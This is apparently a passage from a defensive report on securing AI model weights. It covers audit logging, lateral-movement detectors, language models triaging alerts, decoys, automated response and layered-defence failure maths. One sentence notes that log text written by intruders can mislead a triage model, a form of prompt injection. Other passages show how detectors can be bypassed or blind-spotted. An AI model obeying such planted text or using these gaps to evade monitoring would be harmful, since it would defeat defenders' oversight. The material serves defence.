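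A log of the tokens issued by Microsoft's identity system would not have included the forged ones, because that system had not issued them. MailItemsAccessed recorded activity in the mailbox itself, and when CISA later imitated the intrusion, it concluded that the group could not have avoided leaving entries in that log. The equivalent for an AI developer is a log that records every read of the model weights, whatever credentials the reader presents.

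The State Department had this log because it paid for a premium licence, which few if any of the other victims had done, according to the Board. The licence alone would not have been enough, because few organisations analysed this very large log in detail and smaller ones would struggle to. The State Department's rules drew on three years of experience with unusual mailbox access.

After the discovery, Microsoft switched on the extra logging for the victims it had identified, but it could not supply entries that it had never collected. This left several gaps:

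- The US Commerce Department could not fully assess what the intruders had done. Microsoft first told it that they had taken data on 21 June, but later logs showed access from 6 June.
- The UK's National Cyber Security Centre could not verify Microsoft's account of earlier activity, because the British victims did not have the log either.
- The intrusion may have begun before 15 May, the date Microsoft gave, since standard practice was to keep logs for only 30 days.

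Microsoft also did not know how the group had obtained the key. It investigated 46 hypotheses but had not settled the question nine months later. It suspected a link with the group's intrusion into its corporate network between April and August 2021, but had no specific evidence. A company that kept all its logs for 18 months would have deleted those from that period by June 2023, which is a good reason to keep records about signing keys and model weights longer than other records.

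Microsoft invalidated the stolen key in June 2023. Board member Robert Joyce (2024) wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board – Microsoft Study* that the company also responded with a wider programme, the Secure Future Initiative. The Board recommended that all cloud providers include a minimum standard of audit logging by default, at no extra charge. A developer that rents its cluster should check which logs its contract includes and switch them on before it needs them.

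## Automated detection: finding lateral movement in the logs

The fictional developer collects 600 GB of logs a day, and the intrusion through laptop 602 left five short entries in them. No team could read that much, so software has to pick out the few events an analyst should see.

### Rules, baselines and graphs

The oldest approach is a fixed rule. An analyst works out what trace an intruder's action leaves, writes a condition that matches it, and runs the condition on old logs to see how often legitimate work also matches. After the intrusion, the fictional company could write a rule that raises an alert whenever the author and reviewer of a code change have signed in from the same laptop within a day, and whoever received the alert would immediately know what it meant.

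A detection rule catches only the techniques its author anticipated. Larroche (2026), in *On Fair and Realistic Performance Evaluations for Graph-Based Lateral Movement Detectors*, points out that intruders can move between machines in many ways, often with administrators' own tools. The defender therefore needs many rules, and some of them will keep matching ordinary maintenance. Language models can draft some of these rules. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes a system that drafts rules for cloud services from published threat reports, with 92% precision and 98% recall.

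Statistical baselines do not need a description of the attack. In 1980 James Anderson, an early researcher in the field, suggested looking for accounts used at abnormal times, abnormally often, or to read abnormal amounts of data. The software measures a quantity for each user or machine over a training period, calculates its mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, and then scores each new day's value *x*:

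*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*.

If Okafor's account normally signs in to four servers a day, with a standard deviation of two, a day with 40 servers scores 18 and clearly deserves a look. Most cases are less obvious. If values follow a bell curve, about 0.13% of ordinary days exceed a threshold of 3. Monitoring ten quantities for each of 1,000 employees would then produce about 13 false alarms a day. Real activity has more extreme days than a bell curve predicts, so the actual number would probably be higher.

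Okafor's baseline would not have helped in the example anyway, because the account signed in once, to a familiar login node, at an hour when engineers often work. The odd part was the connection between a finance laptop and a login node.

Graph methods treat each machine as a point and each login as an arrow from one machine to another. They learn which arrows normally occur and raise an alert for improbable ones. Some combine all the logins from the training period into one graph, some build a series of snapshots, and some keep the exact time of every login. According to Larroche, a more detailed graph preserves more evidence but takes more computation and adds noise that can cause false alarms.

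Flagging every new arrow does not work in a large company. *Hopper* (Ho, Dhiman and colleagues, 2021) calculated that this would have produced more than 1,600 alerts a month at the cloud storage company Dropbox, even after filtering out most of the irrelevant logins. People use machines they rarely touch when they join the company, come back from a long holiday or take a turn on call.

### Why most alerts are false

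Hostile logins are so rare that even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, derived this from Bayes' theorem. If *I* means that an event belongs to an intrusion and *A* that the detector raises an alarm, the share of alarms that are real is

P(*I*|*A*) = P(*I*) P(*A*|*I*) / [P(*I*) P(*A*|*I*) + P(not *I*) P(*A*|not *I*)].

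Suppose a network records a million logins a day and one of them is hostile. The detector catches 95% of hostile logins and wrongly flags 0.01% of the others. Then

P(*I*|*A*) = (0.000001 × 0.95) / (0.000001 × 0.95 + 0.999999 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0094.

About 101 alerts arrive each day, and fewer than 1% are real. At 15 minutes each, they take 25 hours to check. Changing the two rates has very different effects:

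| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Alerts a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.01% | 101 | 0.9% |
| 100% | 0.01% | 101 | 1.0% |
| 95% | 0.001% | 11 | 8.7% |
| 50% | 0.0001% | 1.5 | 33% |

Catching every intrusion would barely change the share of alerts that are real, while cutting false alarms tenfold would raise it to about 9%. Axelsson's own example was a small office with a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. He found that with a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000, about two-thirds of a detector's alerts would be real if it caught everything, and 58% if it caught 70%. He doubted that detectors could reach such a low rate, and thought that staff who saw mostly false alarms would soon ignore every alarm.

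The detector in the last row of the table misses half of all hostile logins, but an intruder usually has to make several. If there are five and the detector has an independent 50% chance of catching each, the probability that it catches at least one is 1 − 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or 97%. The true figure would be lower because steps in the same intrusion tend to resemble one another, but a defender can still accept some missed logins in exchange for fewer false alarms.

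*CORTEX* (2025) cites research that puts the share of false positives among real alerts at close to 99%, and industry reports that put it at 40–45%. Part of the gap may come from differences in whether an alert that correctly describes legitimate work counts as a false positive.

### Following the path instead of the login

Hopper, the system that Ho and colleagues built at Dropbox, reduces false alarms by looking for two steps that an intruder usually has to take. An ordinary employee's account rarely has access to what the intruder wants, so the intruder has to switch to another person's credentials and then use them on a machine that the employee couldn't access. Legitimate users seldom do both.

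A login record shows only one step, so Hopper has to reconstruct the rest:

1. It discards logins that give no real access to the receiving machine, such as print jobs, along with routine automation that the security team has approved.
2. For each remaining login, it looks for earlier logins into the machine where that login began. It goes back 24 hours, the longest session that Dropbox allowed, and repeats the search from each earlier login.
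3. It works out who started each path. If the path begins on a laptop, that is the laptop's owner.
4. It compares the account names along the path. If they are all the same, Hopper treats the path as harmless.
5. If the account clearly changed, Hopper raises an alert when the path includes a machine that the person who started it has not used in the past 30 days.

Hopper sometimes can't tell whether someone switched accounts. If Alice and Bob have both logged in to a server and someone then logs in from it to another machine as Bob, that could be Bob himself or an intruder who came from Alice's laptop and switched to Bob's account. If the possible path from Alice's laptop also leads to a machine that is new to Alice, Hopper calculates a score from three features. For each login on the path, it counts the past days on which that login occurred. The first feature is the lowest count among the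 logins before the switch, and the second is the lowest count among the logins from the switch onwards. The third is the number of days on which anyone went from the path's first machine to its last.

For each feature, Hopper calculates the share of past paths that were more common, then multiplies the three shares. A path rarer than 99% of past paths on one feature, 98% on another and 95% on the third scores 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.92. Hopper raises an alert if the score would have placed the path among the most suspicious of the past month. The security team specifies how many alerts it can handle, which was five a day in the main test.

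In the fictional intrusion, Okafor's account was used to sign in from Ortiz's laptop, so the switch from one user's credentials to another's was clear. Ortiz works in finance and had presumably never used a login node. Hopper could have raised an alert at 01:06, about an hour before the malicious job read the weights.

Administrators can give Hopper a list of hardened gateways that require strong authentication for every login, and Hopper then treats any onward login from a listed gateway as made by the account's real owner. If the fictional company listed its two login nodes without requiring a hardware key for every login, Hopper would stop tracing paths at those nodes, which every intruder coming from a laptop has to pass through.

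Ho and colleagues tested the system on 15 months of Dropbox's records, which covered about 784 million logins between 2,327 machines. Dropbox had never found a real case of lateral movement, so the researchers inserted 326 simulated attacks that started from the machines of 50 randomly chosen employees. Some spread as widely as possible, like ransomware, while others headed for an important server or used only connections that legitimate users had made before. The data also included one attack by Dropbox's red team, security staff who imitate intruders.

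Hopper detected 309 of the 327 attacks, or 94.5%, including the red team's. Over 396 days it raised 3,560 false alarms, about nine a day. An earlier detector that looks for structurally unusual logins raised 27,927 false alarms in finding the same number of attacks. Both detectors worked on the filtered data, so the eightfold difference comes from how Hopper analyses paths. The filter also matters because it removed 99.6% of the logins in the test period. Hopper's false alarms were 0.12% of the remaining logins, but only one in 200,000 of the original total.

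Nine of the 18 missed attacks were missed because of errors in the company's records, such as the wrong owner for a machine. The other nine used only common connections, and the detector would have caught them with a budget of 11 alerts a day.

This is strong evidence by the standards of the field, since the data came from a working company and the researchers did not look at the red team's attack until they had finalised the design. But one real exercise is a very small sample, and the same people wrote the detector and the simulated attacks. Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that Hopper suits companies with tight permissions. Of the 50 starting employees, 37 had no route to a high-value server or would have had to use at least one rare connection. Where many people have broad access, an intruder may not need to switch accounts. A dishonest employee who is already allowed to read the weights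 does not need to either. Hopper can also miss malware that moves without a person directing it, which is one reason Ho and colleagues recommend combining it with binary allowlisting.

### The Los Alamos data and the collapse of its records

Few companies will publish their login records, so most researchers have relied on a dataset that Los Alamos National Laboratory released in 2015. It covers 58 days on a real network. *SENTINEL-RL* (2026) counts about 1.65 billion events, 12,425 users and 17,684 machines in it. A red team attacked the network during the first 30 days, and the laboratory labelled some of the hostile logins.

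Several well-known detectors learned from this data. Euler, by Isaiah King and Howie Huang, divides the logins into a series of snapshots. A graph neural network describes each machine by its connections in one snapshot, and a second network carries that description forward in time. Euler then estimates how likely each new connection is. Argus works similarly. Pikachu learns from logins in the order they occurred. All three had excellent results in their original papers.

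In July 2026 Larroche, who works at France's national cybersecurity agency, tested them again under stricter conditions. One of his two measures, the AUC, is the chance that a detector gives a random hostile login a higher score than a random harmless one, so 50% is no better than guessing. The other, average precision, is the share of alerts that are real, averaged over all levels of detection. He also used OpTC, a simulated network that the US defence research agency DARPA published in 2020.

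| Detector and test data | AUC, original | AUC, repeated | Average precision, original | Average precision, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pikachu, Los Alamos | 94% | 78.3% | Not reported | 0.00% |
| Euler, Los Alamos | 99.1% | 98.0% | 5.23% | 0.02% |
| Argus, Los Alamos | 99.8% | 98.4% | 32.27% | 0.09% |
| Argus, OpTC, all hostile activity | 99.7% | 79.8% | 80.74% | 3.36% |
| Argus, OpTC, lateral movement only | – | 43.2% | – | 0.01% |

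On the Los Alamos data, Argus still ranks hostile logins far above most harmless ones, but its average precision is only 0.09%, or roughly one real event in every 1,100 flagged. Axelsson's argument explains the low precision. Only 702 of the 370 million logins in Larroche's test set are hostile, about two in a million, so even the small fraction of harmless logins with high scores vastly outnumbers them. Larroche counted every login separately, but an analyst would group repeated ones, so the daily workload would be a little lighter than these figures imply.

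The original results were better mainly because the tests were easier. Pikachu's test left out most of the users the red team had not compromised, although a defender cannot know in advance which users those are. Euler's test included only one sign-in protocol, the one the attackers used. On OpTC, some researchers counted about 25,000 connections as lateral movement because they labelled all traffic from a compromised machine that way, whereas Larroche could confirm only 249.

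Even a fair score on the Los Alamos data would be weak evidence of how well a detector would work on an AI developer's own network. All the labelled logins belong to a single simulated intrusion, and almost all come from one machine, so the detector may have learned the habits of that one red team. The data are also more than ten years old, so they contain no activity like that of today's AI agents.

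The dataset is still popular. *SENTINEL-RL*, from September 2026, calls it the "definitive proving ground" for this research. New methods also keep appearing, such as *CyberGFM* (2026), which treats random walks through the login graph as sentences and trains on them as a language model would. Developers choosing a detector should run it on their own logs, with attacks staged by their own red team, and count the false alarms per day.

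### Language models that check the alerts

Even a good detector produces alerts that somebody has to check. Triage is deciding which alerts to dismiss and which to pass on for a full investigation, and several research groups have tried using language models for this. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised every real attack in one set of alerts and dismissed 46 of the 50 false ones. On another set, GPT-5 dismissed all 30 false alerts but missed one of the five attacks.

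In that test the models received a selected recording of network traffic with each alert. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues made the task more realistic in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026). They gave the model only the alert and let it search a SIEM for evidence. They replayed four days of recorded activity and sampled 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from an attack. They tested GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, with five common ways of organising its work.

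All five approaches did badly, missing between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. Much depended on whether the model's searches found anything. In one approach, where each result guides the next search, the model dismissed 30.3% of attacks when it found at least one record and 98.6% when it found none. An empty result may only mean that the model searched in the wrong place. Telling the model to review its own decisions made the results worse. In one approach, it corrected 16 errors but turned 79 correct decisions into wrong ones.

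Tsegai and colleagues then divided the work between separate copies of the model. One plans the searches and proposes a decision, another runs the searches, and a third challenges the proposal without seeing the reasoning behind it. A fourth judges the dispute and requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. This system, AIDA, missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. Of the roughly 230 alerts it passed on, about 218 were real. It scored almost as well with Qwen3.5 9B, an openly available model small enough to run inside an isolated network.

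The improvement over the other approaches is convincing, but the sample of alerts makes the absolute numbers hard to interpret. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A filter that passed on only the alerts from those two rules would have missed five attack alerts and raised no false alarms, which is better than AIDA did. The comparison is unfair because AIDA was not given this pattern, but a sample that one simple filter can sort is a weak test of judgement. Nearly all the attack alerts also concerned scanning early in an intrusion, and none were labelled as lateral movement.

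Real attacks are also a much smaller share of alerts in practice. If a company had 10,000 alerts a day, 1% of them real, and AIDA's error rates held, analysts would review about 213 alerts instead of 10,000, and about 97 of those would be real.

Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) did test lateral movement in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*. They gave five models system logs from 51 harmless and hostile scenarios and asked them to explain what had happened. The models did well at spotting stolen data, but on the other tasks they often reported harmless activity as an attack, especially when they saw odd file names or a lot of activity. Larger models were not always better, and a more compact version of the logs helped some models on every task. These models were given the relevant log lines. In Tsegai's test, models had to find the evidence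 themselves, and they erred towards dismissing possible attacks. Developers therefore need to test a triage model with the same access to logs that it will have in practice.

Searching raw logs without any alert is harder still. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) tested whether models could find the exact times of hostile events in Windows logs. Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn’t ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports that each search covered 75,000 to 135,000 records and allowed 50 queries. To pass, a model had to find more than half the events for every attack tactic tested, and none of the 11 models did. Simbian, the company behind the test, sells security software. The results date from spring 2026, so newer models may do better.

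Logs, like outside code, can contain text that an intruder wrote to mislead the model, for example in file names. Letting the model sort and explain alerts is safer than letting it delete them. Analysts can then check a random sample of the alerts it dismissed.

### A quiet enclave and a noisy cluster

In a weight enclave, detection can start from a list of all expected activity. The inference servers load the model when they start, evaluation jobs read it, and a nightly check compares files with the gold image. At SL4, RAND asks that every interaction with the weights match a known legitimate one, which extends default deny to behaviour.

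The small number of events eases the base-rate problem. If the fictional company's enclave has 200 interactions with the weights a day, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of them raises two false alarms. The same detector would raise 10,000 on a network with a million logins a day. An enclave can therefore use strict rules that would raise too many false alarms on a busier network.

However, known interactions have to be defined narrowly. The malicious job in the example was an evaluation job that read the whole model, as evaluation jobs do. To catch it, the rule would also have to check where the job came from, for instance by confirming that the author and reviewer had approved it from their own laptops.

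A research cluster has no stable pattern for a detector to learn. Researchers start new jobs every day, on different servers each time, and a new project can change everyone's habits in a week. AI agents that run experiments add more activity at all hours. If 200 agents each contact ten servers a day for the first time, they create 2,000 new connections daily, more than Dropbox's filtered data contained in a month.

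Agents also make Hopper's clues less reliable. Its filter treats a login as automated only if it recurs on at least half of all days, but an agent that chooses its own next step may never repeat itself. An agent may also have good reason to switch from an employee's account to a service account, because if it works under the employee's name, the logs do not show whether the employee or the agent acted.

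If the company gives each agent its own identity and records the task it received, a detector can compare the agent's connections with that task instead of with last month's traffic. An agent assigned to tune one model has no reason to contact the build servers, so the detector can flag that connection even if the agent's other behaviour is unusual too.

### Fake weights as a tripwire

A decoy is something that no honest user needs, placed where an intruder may find it. The fictional company could put a large file with a convincing name on a storage server and raise an alert whenever anyone opens it. Fake passwords on laptops can help detect lateral movement in the same way. Decoys avoid most of the base-rate problem because they should have almost no legitimate use. The remaining false alarms come from backup software, search tools and curious employees, and the company can exclude the known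 programs.

Decoys may also waste an intruder's time. If transfers were limited to 50 GB a year, an intruder who copied 100 GB of decoy data would lose two years.

RAND notes that many experts doubt the value of decoys. If a server holds one real model and nine fakes, an intruder who picks at random has a 90% chance of opening a fake first. But an intruder who watches which file the running jobs load will avoid the fakes, and an insider may already know which model is real. Realistic fakes also need upkeep, because a file that nobody has updated for a year stands out. A few decoys take little effort and may catch a careless intruder, but a lack of alerts from them is not evidence that the network is free of intruders.

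### Letting the software respond

Software can respond to an alert in seconds by ending a session, isolating a machine or closing a connection. The main obstacle to fully automatic responses is the false-alarm rate. Researchers had proposed such responses by the late 1980s, and Axelsson wrote in 1999 that the idea still needed a great deal of research.

Let *p* be the chance that an alert is real, *L* the loss that a quick response would prevent, and *C* the cost of responding to a false alarm. Responding automatically makes sense when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, or

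*L* / *C* > (1 − *p*) / *p*.

For the first detector in the base-rate example, *p* is 0.94%, so the prevented loss must be at least 105 times the loss caused by a mistake. Cutting false alarms tenfold lowers the required ratio to about 10.5.

The theft of a leading model would easily justify either ratio, but most alerts concern something much less serious, and false alarms add up. If the software makes an employee sign in again with a hardware key, a false alarm takes perhaps a minute, and a hundred a day are tolerable. If it isolates one server in a training job that runs on 450, the whole job may stop. An hour's interruption then wastes 450 server-hours, and a hundred false alarms a day would make training impossible.

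*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses waiting-time policies, under which the defender waits for a set period before acting. These policies are a middle course between acting on every signal, which is expensive, and ignoring them all, which makes the detector pointless. Waiting allows more evidence to accumulate but also gives a real intruder more time.

An intruder who learns what triggers automatic responses could also set off false alarms to lock administrators out or persuade the company to switch the system off. Companies therefore usually exempt some emergency accounts from automatic suspension, and those accounts need especially close monitoring.

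It helps to choose responses that are narrow and easy to reverse. In an enclave used for internal work, the software could close the outgoing connection for 15 minutes whenever an unknown program reads the weights. Training inside the enclave would continue, and a false alarm would only make some researchers wait for their results. On a public service, the same response would cut off every customer, so the company would probably want a person to confirm it first.

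## How the layers combine, and how they fail together

The intruder who started on laptop 602 got past all three controls by using permitted connections and approved programs and leaving only ordinary-looking log entries. Together, the three controls still give more protection than their separate descriptions suggest, because each makes the others work better.

### What each control does for the others

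Segmentation reduces what analysts have to watch. At the fictional developer, every permitted route from a laptop to the weights passes through the same five machines. Analysts who concentrate on those machines have far fewer sign-ins to check and therefore far fewer false alarms. Segmentation also keeps laptops from reaching the log store and the server that manages the allowlist.

Allowlisting makes unusual programs stand out. Unfamiliar programs start all the time on an ordinary research server, but an attempt to start one on an enclave server deserves immediate investigation. RAND makes a similar point about devices with few functions, such as Chromebooks, which offer an attacker fewer ways in and produce less noise, so the security team can pursue any unexpected behaviour.

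Logs can show that segmentation or allowlisting has stopped working. The firewall would allow the direct connection that the administrator opened from a login node to an enclave server, but a daily comparison of network flows with the original list of permitted flows would expose it. If EDR records a program that nobody approved, the allowlist on that machine is probably off or has an exception. The company has to store the approved lists separately from the live settings, or a single change could alter both.

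### Multiplying the failure rates

Suppose each of the three controls fails to stop one intrusion in ten. If the failures are independent, the chance that an intruder gets past all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%.

Some security specialists distrust such calculations because attackers act deliberately, not at random. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, reply that the defender still does not know what the attacker will do or when. A probability can express how strongly the defender believes something, even about an event that happens only once. They expect this approach to be useful mainly for comparing designs and making people state their assumptions, not for making precise predictions.

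The assumption of independence is harder to defend. Littlewood and Strigini, who study the reliability of software, call claims of independent failure "hard to justify and rarely (if ever) correct". Reliability engineers often correct for this by assuming that a share *β* of each layer's failures has a common cause, which disables all the layers at once. If each of *n* layers fails with probability *q*, the chance that they all fail is roughly

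P = *βq* + [(1 − *β*)*q*]<sup>*n*</sup>.

If three layers each have a 10% failure rate and a tenth of those failures share one cause, the chance that all three fail together is 0.01 + 0.09<sup>3</sup>, or about 1.1%. That is more than ten times the 0.1% chance if the layers failed independently.

| Number of layers | No shared cause | 1% of failures share a cause | 10% of failures share a cause |
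|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.20% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 0.11% | 1.0% |
| 8 | 0.000001% | 0.10% | 1.0% |

In the last column, going from three layers to eight hardly helps, because the shared cause alone accounts for a 1% chance of failure. A company with three layers would gain much more by finding and removing most of the shared causes.

### Causes that several layers share

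Several systems at a typical company could disable or mislead all three controls:

| Shared cause | Effect on segmentation | Effect on allowlisting | Effect on monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity provider | Intruder passes identity checks as someone else | Intruder can approve programs as someone else | Logs name an innocent employee |
| Administrator accounts | Firewall rules can change | New programs can join the list | Logging can stop |
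| Device-management tools | Laptops can receive new network settings | Harmful programs can arrive through a trusted installer | Logging software can disappear |
| Security agents | Filtering on the machine can fail | Programs can run unchecked | The machine can stop reporting |
| Hypervisor or cloud control plane | Machines can move between zones | Disks can change from outside the operating system | Agents inside a virtual machine may see nothing |

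Attackers already aim at some of these systems. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises more than 500,000 hours of investigations in 2025 by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. It reports that ransomware groups attacked backups, identity services and the systems that manage virtual machines. By taking over a hypervisor, they could bypass the defences inside every virtual machine on it. A hypervisor's position makes it a good place for a filter, but also means that its compromise can make several layers fail together.

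Kutscher recommends giving virtualisation and management platforms the strictest access rules and keeping backups outside the main corporate directory. An AI developer can apply the same idea to its three controls. The people who edit firewall rules should not be able to edit the allowlist or the log store, and the enclave should have its own administrator accounts. Separate accounts help much less if they all depend on one identity provider, because an intruder who controls it can impersonate every administrator.

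A firewall, a log collector and an allowlist server from three suppliers might all contain the same version of OpenSSL, a software library that encrypts internet connections. RAND counted 21 high-severity flaws in OpenSSL over about nine years. A company therefore needs an inventory that lists the software inside its security products as well as the products themselves.

A layer that does not depend on a shared system can keep working when that system fails, as the mailbox log did when Storm-0558 forged sign-in tokens.

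### The race against the intruder

Layers also create more opportunities to detect an intruder. Suppose each step has a 30% chance of detection, independent of the others. The chance of detecting an intruder on the five-step path that segmentation created is 1 − 0.7<sup>5</sup>, or 83%, compared with 30% on a one-step path. But by the fifth step the intruder has already reached the target. The chance of detection before then is 1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or 76%.

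A shared cause of failure lowers this estimate too. If there is a 10% chance that log collection is down throughout the intrusion, the chance of detection before the last step falls from 76% to 68%.

Detection helps only if enough time is left to respond:

time to detect + time to respond < time the attack takes.

Attackers are leaving defenders less time to respond. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) defines "breakout time" as the time between an attacker's first access and first move onto another system. For criminal intrusions in 2025, it reported an average of 29 minutes and a fastest case of 27 seconds. The average was 65% faster than in 2024, which implies about 48 minutes that year. In one intrusion, attackers began removing data within four minutes of getting in. These figures come from a company that sells products promising a faster response. The average also can include only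 intrusions in which the attacker moved to another system, so it isn't an estimate for all attacks.

If every step on the five-step path took 29 minutes, the intruder would reach the target after 145 minutes. Assume that each step leaves its trace when it ends, and that "response time" covers everything from that trace to the moment the intruder loses access:

| Response time | Steps at which detection comes early enough | Chance of stopping the intruder |
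|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | First four | 76% |
| 30 minutes | First three | 66% |
| 1 hour | First two | 51% |
| 2 hours | None | 0% |

The same detector is therefore much more useful to a company that can respond quickly. If each step took 27 seconds, the whole path would take two and a quarter minutes, and only an automatic response would have much chance of working.

In some intrusions, one group breaks in and then hands its access to a second group, which may install ransomware. Kutscher reports that the median time between the break-in and the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools in advance. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, a news article on the report, this pattern appeared in only 9% of the 2025 investigations,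 up from 4% in 2022. The 22 seconds also exclude the time the second group needs to reach anything valuable. Still, an alert left in a queue until morning may be read too late, so Kutscher sensibly concludes that defenders should treat a routine malware alert as a warning of a second intrusion.

Other attackers stay for a long time. In Mandiant's investigations, the median dwell time, the period between the start of an intrusion and its discovery, rose from 11 days to 14. Mandiant attributes the rise mainly to espionage and to North Korean IT workers, who take jobs under false identities. The median for each was 122 days. Some intruders who installed a hidden program called BRICKSTORM on network equipment stayed for nearly 400 days, partly because such equipment usually cannot run EDR.

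The victim organisation was the first to detect the intrusion in 52% of the cases, compared with 43% in 2024. The cases include only intrusions that somebody eventually discovered, so they don't measure how long undiscovered intruders stay.

The egress limit can matter more than any earlier step in preventing weight theft because it lengthens the attack so much. With a cap of 50 GB a year, an intruder could remove at most 17 GB in 122 days and 55 GB in 400 days, still short of the 100 GB a thief might need for a useful copy of the fictional company's model. On the public service, an intruder who could use the whole output channel would need only 47 days. A defender who took as long to detect the intruder as in a typical espionage case would therefore probably lose the weights on the public service but keep them behind the cap.

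A company can also slow down procedures where an intruder would benefit from speed. At SL4, RAND wants at least 24 hours between the proposal and approval of any change to the code through which people use the weights. The fictional intruder wrote, approved and built a malicious change in one night. With a 24-hour wait, the real Okafor and Lind would have been at work and could have noticed a change under their names. The delay helps only if people look at pending changes. The company also needs a safe exception for urgent security fixes.

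### Two, four and eight independent layers

RAND requires two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. The number rises with the attacker's ability to find unexpected ways through. At SL3, the attacker may occasionally know of a software flaw that the supplier has not discovered. At SL4, the attacker probably knows of many such flaws, and at SL5 the attacker can find new ones quickly.

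A defender needs more layers against a stronger attacker. RAND does not give failure rates for the layers, but hypothetical rates illustrate the point. If two independent layers each fail 10% of the time, there is a 1% chance that both fail. If the attacker can defeat each layer 32% of the time, the defender needs four independent layers to keep the chance that all of them fail at about 1%. At 56%, the defender needs eight.

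Segmentation, allowlisting and monitoring count as three independent layers only if each could protect the weights without the other two. Monitoring, for example, cannot stop an attacker by itself. A layer in RAND's sense will often combine several controls. At the fictional company, one layer could be the enclave's boundary, with its own accounts, allowlist and monitoring, and another could be the low-bandwidth cable that carries data out. The physical cap in the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues would likewise qualify.

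RAND wants reviewers and red teams to test each layer independently, and to count the failure of one layer as a failure of the whole system. The rule is strict because the weights might still be safe behind the other layers. But testing the complete system mostly tests the outermost layer. If that layer stops 20 simulated attacks, the company learns nothing about the layers behind it.

Testing each layer separately also takes far fewer attempts. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of attacks get through the complete system, a company would need to run about 3,000 simulated attacks without a single success. To show with the same confidence that one layer fails less than 10% of the time, it would need 29 attacks without a success, or 87 for all three layers.

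To test an inner layer, the company gives the testers whatever an intruder would have gained by defeating the outer ones. RAND's red teams can receive employee credentials, the system's code and any other access they need to examine a different part of it. The fictional company could first give its testers administrator rights on a research server and see whether they can enter the enclave, then give them an enclave server and see whether they can exceed the egress limit. To detect a failure of isolation, RAND also suggests, at SL4, placing harmless software next to the weights and having it continually try to contact an outside computer.

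These tests can miss a common cause of failure. If the enclave boundary and the logging system each fail 10% of the time, the results do not show whether both fail in the same cases. The company should also run tests that begin with the testers in control of one shared system, such as the identity provider, and record every layer that fails as a result.

### Choosing layers with different weaknesses

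Littlewood and Strigini describe three ways to make layers fail in different circumstances. With separation, the designer keeps causes of failure apart, for example by giving each layer its own power supply and administrators. With forced diversity, the layers use different technology, such as the two encryption devices from different suppliers in the SL5 draft, in the hope that they will not contain the same flaws. With tailored diversity, the designer knows which attacks one layer tends to miss and chooses another that is strong against them.

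Separation alone often achieves less than people expect. Littlewood and Strigini cite experiments with several versions of the same program. The versions tended to fail on the same inputs, so combining them was much less reliable than it would have been if they had failed independently, though still much more reliable on average than using a single version. Imperfect diversity can therefore be worth having, as long as nobody estimates the combined failure rate by multiplying the individual rates.

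For two detectors, A and B, they give the formula

P(both miss) = *Q*<sub>A</sub>*Q*<sub>B</sub> + cov(*θ*<sub>A</sub>, *θ*<sub>B</sub>).

*Q*<sub>A</sub> and *Q*<sub>B</sub> are the average shares of attacks that detectors A and B miss, and *θ*<sub>A</sub> and *θ*<sub>B</sub> are their chances of missing a particular attack. The last term, the covariance, is positive when both tend to miss the same attacks and negative when one tends to catch what the other misses.

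Suppose half the attacks on the fictional company bring their own malware and half use stolen accounts with tools already on the machines. The company has an allowlist and can afford one more control, either a file scanner or a detector that looks for unusual sign-ins. Assume that, within each kind of attack, the controls fail independently:

| Share of attacks missed | Malware | Stolen accounts | Average |
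|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| File scanner | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Sign-in detector | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Allowlist and file scanner together | 1% | 63% | 32% |
| Allowlist and sign-in detector together | 8% | 18% | 13% |

The file scanner is better on average than the sign-in detector, but it is a worse addition to the allowlist because it has the same weakness. Multiplying the averages would mislead the company by making the scanner look like the better choice. It predicts that 20% of attacks would get past the allowlist and scanner, compared with 25% for the allowlist and sign-in detector.

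Attackers who learn about the defences can also change the mix of attacks. If they use only stolen accounts, the first pair misses 63% of attacks and the second misses 18%. Littlewood and Strigini therefore want evaluations to report results for each type of attack as well as an average. Few published tests of intrusion detectors did so when they wrote in 2004.

Copying a defence, or the thing it protects, guards against some failures but can increase the risk of others. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the 13 root servers of the internet's naming system. Placing them in different locations protects the service against a fire at one site, but not against a software flaw that all 13 share. If an attacker can corrupt the whole system through any one server, having 13 may increase the danger. Similarly, a second copy of a model's weights protects the developer against a disk failure but gives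 a thief another target. If each of five copies has an independent 1% chance of being stolen, the chance that at least one is stolen is 4.9%.

### When another layer makes things worse

The main objection to adding layers is that each one brings its own faults. A security agent usually runs with high privileges on every machine, so a flaw in it can give an intruder more access than the program it was supposed to stop would have. Littlewood and Strigini also list false alarms, ownership costs and slower systems among the drawbacks of an extra detector. Staff have to update and understand everything they install, and they make more mistakes as the setup becomes more complicated.

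This objection can be decisive. In the earlier example, where 10% of failures share a cause, a fourth layer reduces the chance of complete failure from 1.07% to 1.01%. But if the new layer's software adds even a 0.1% chance of a new route around all four layers, the total rises to 1.11%, which leaves the company less safe than it was with three layers.

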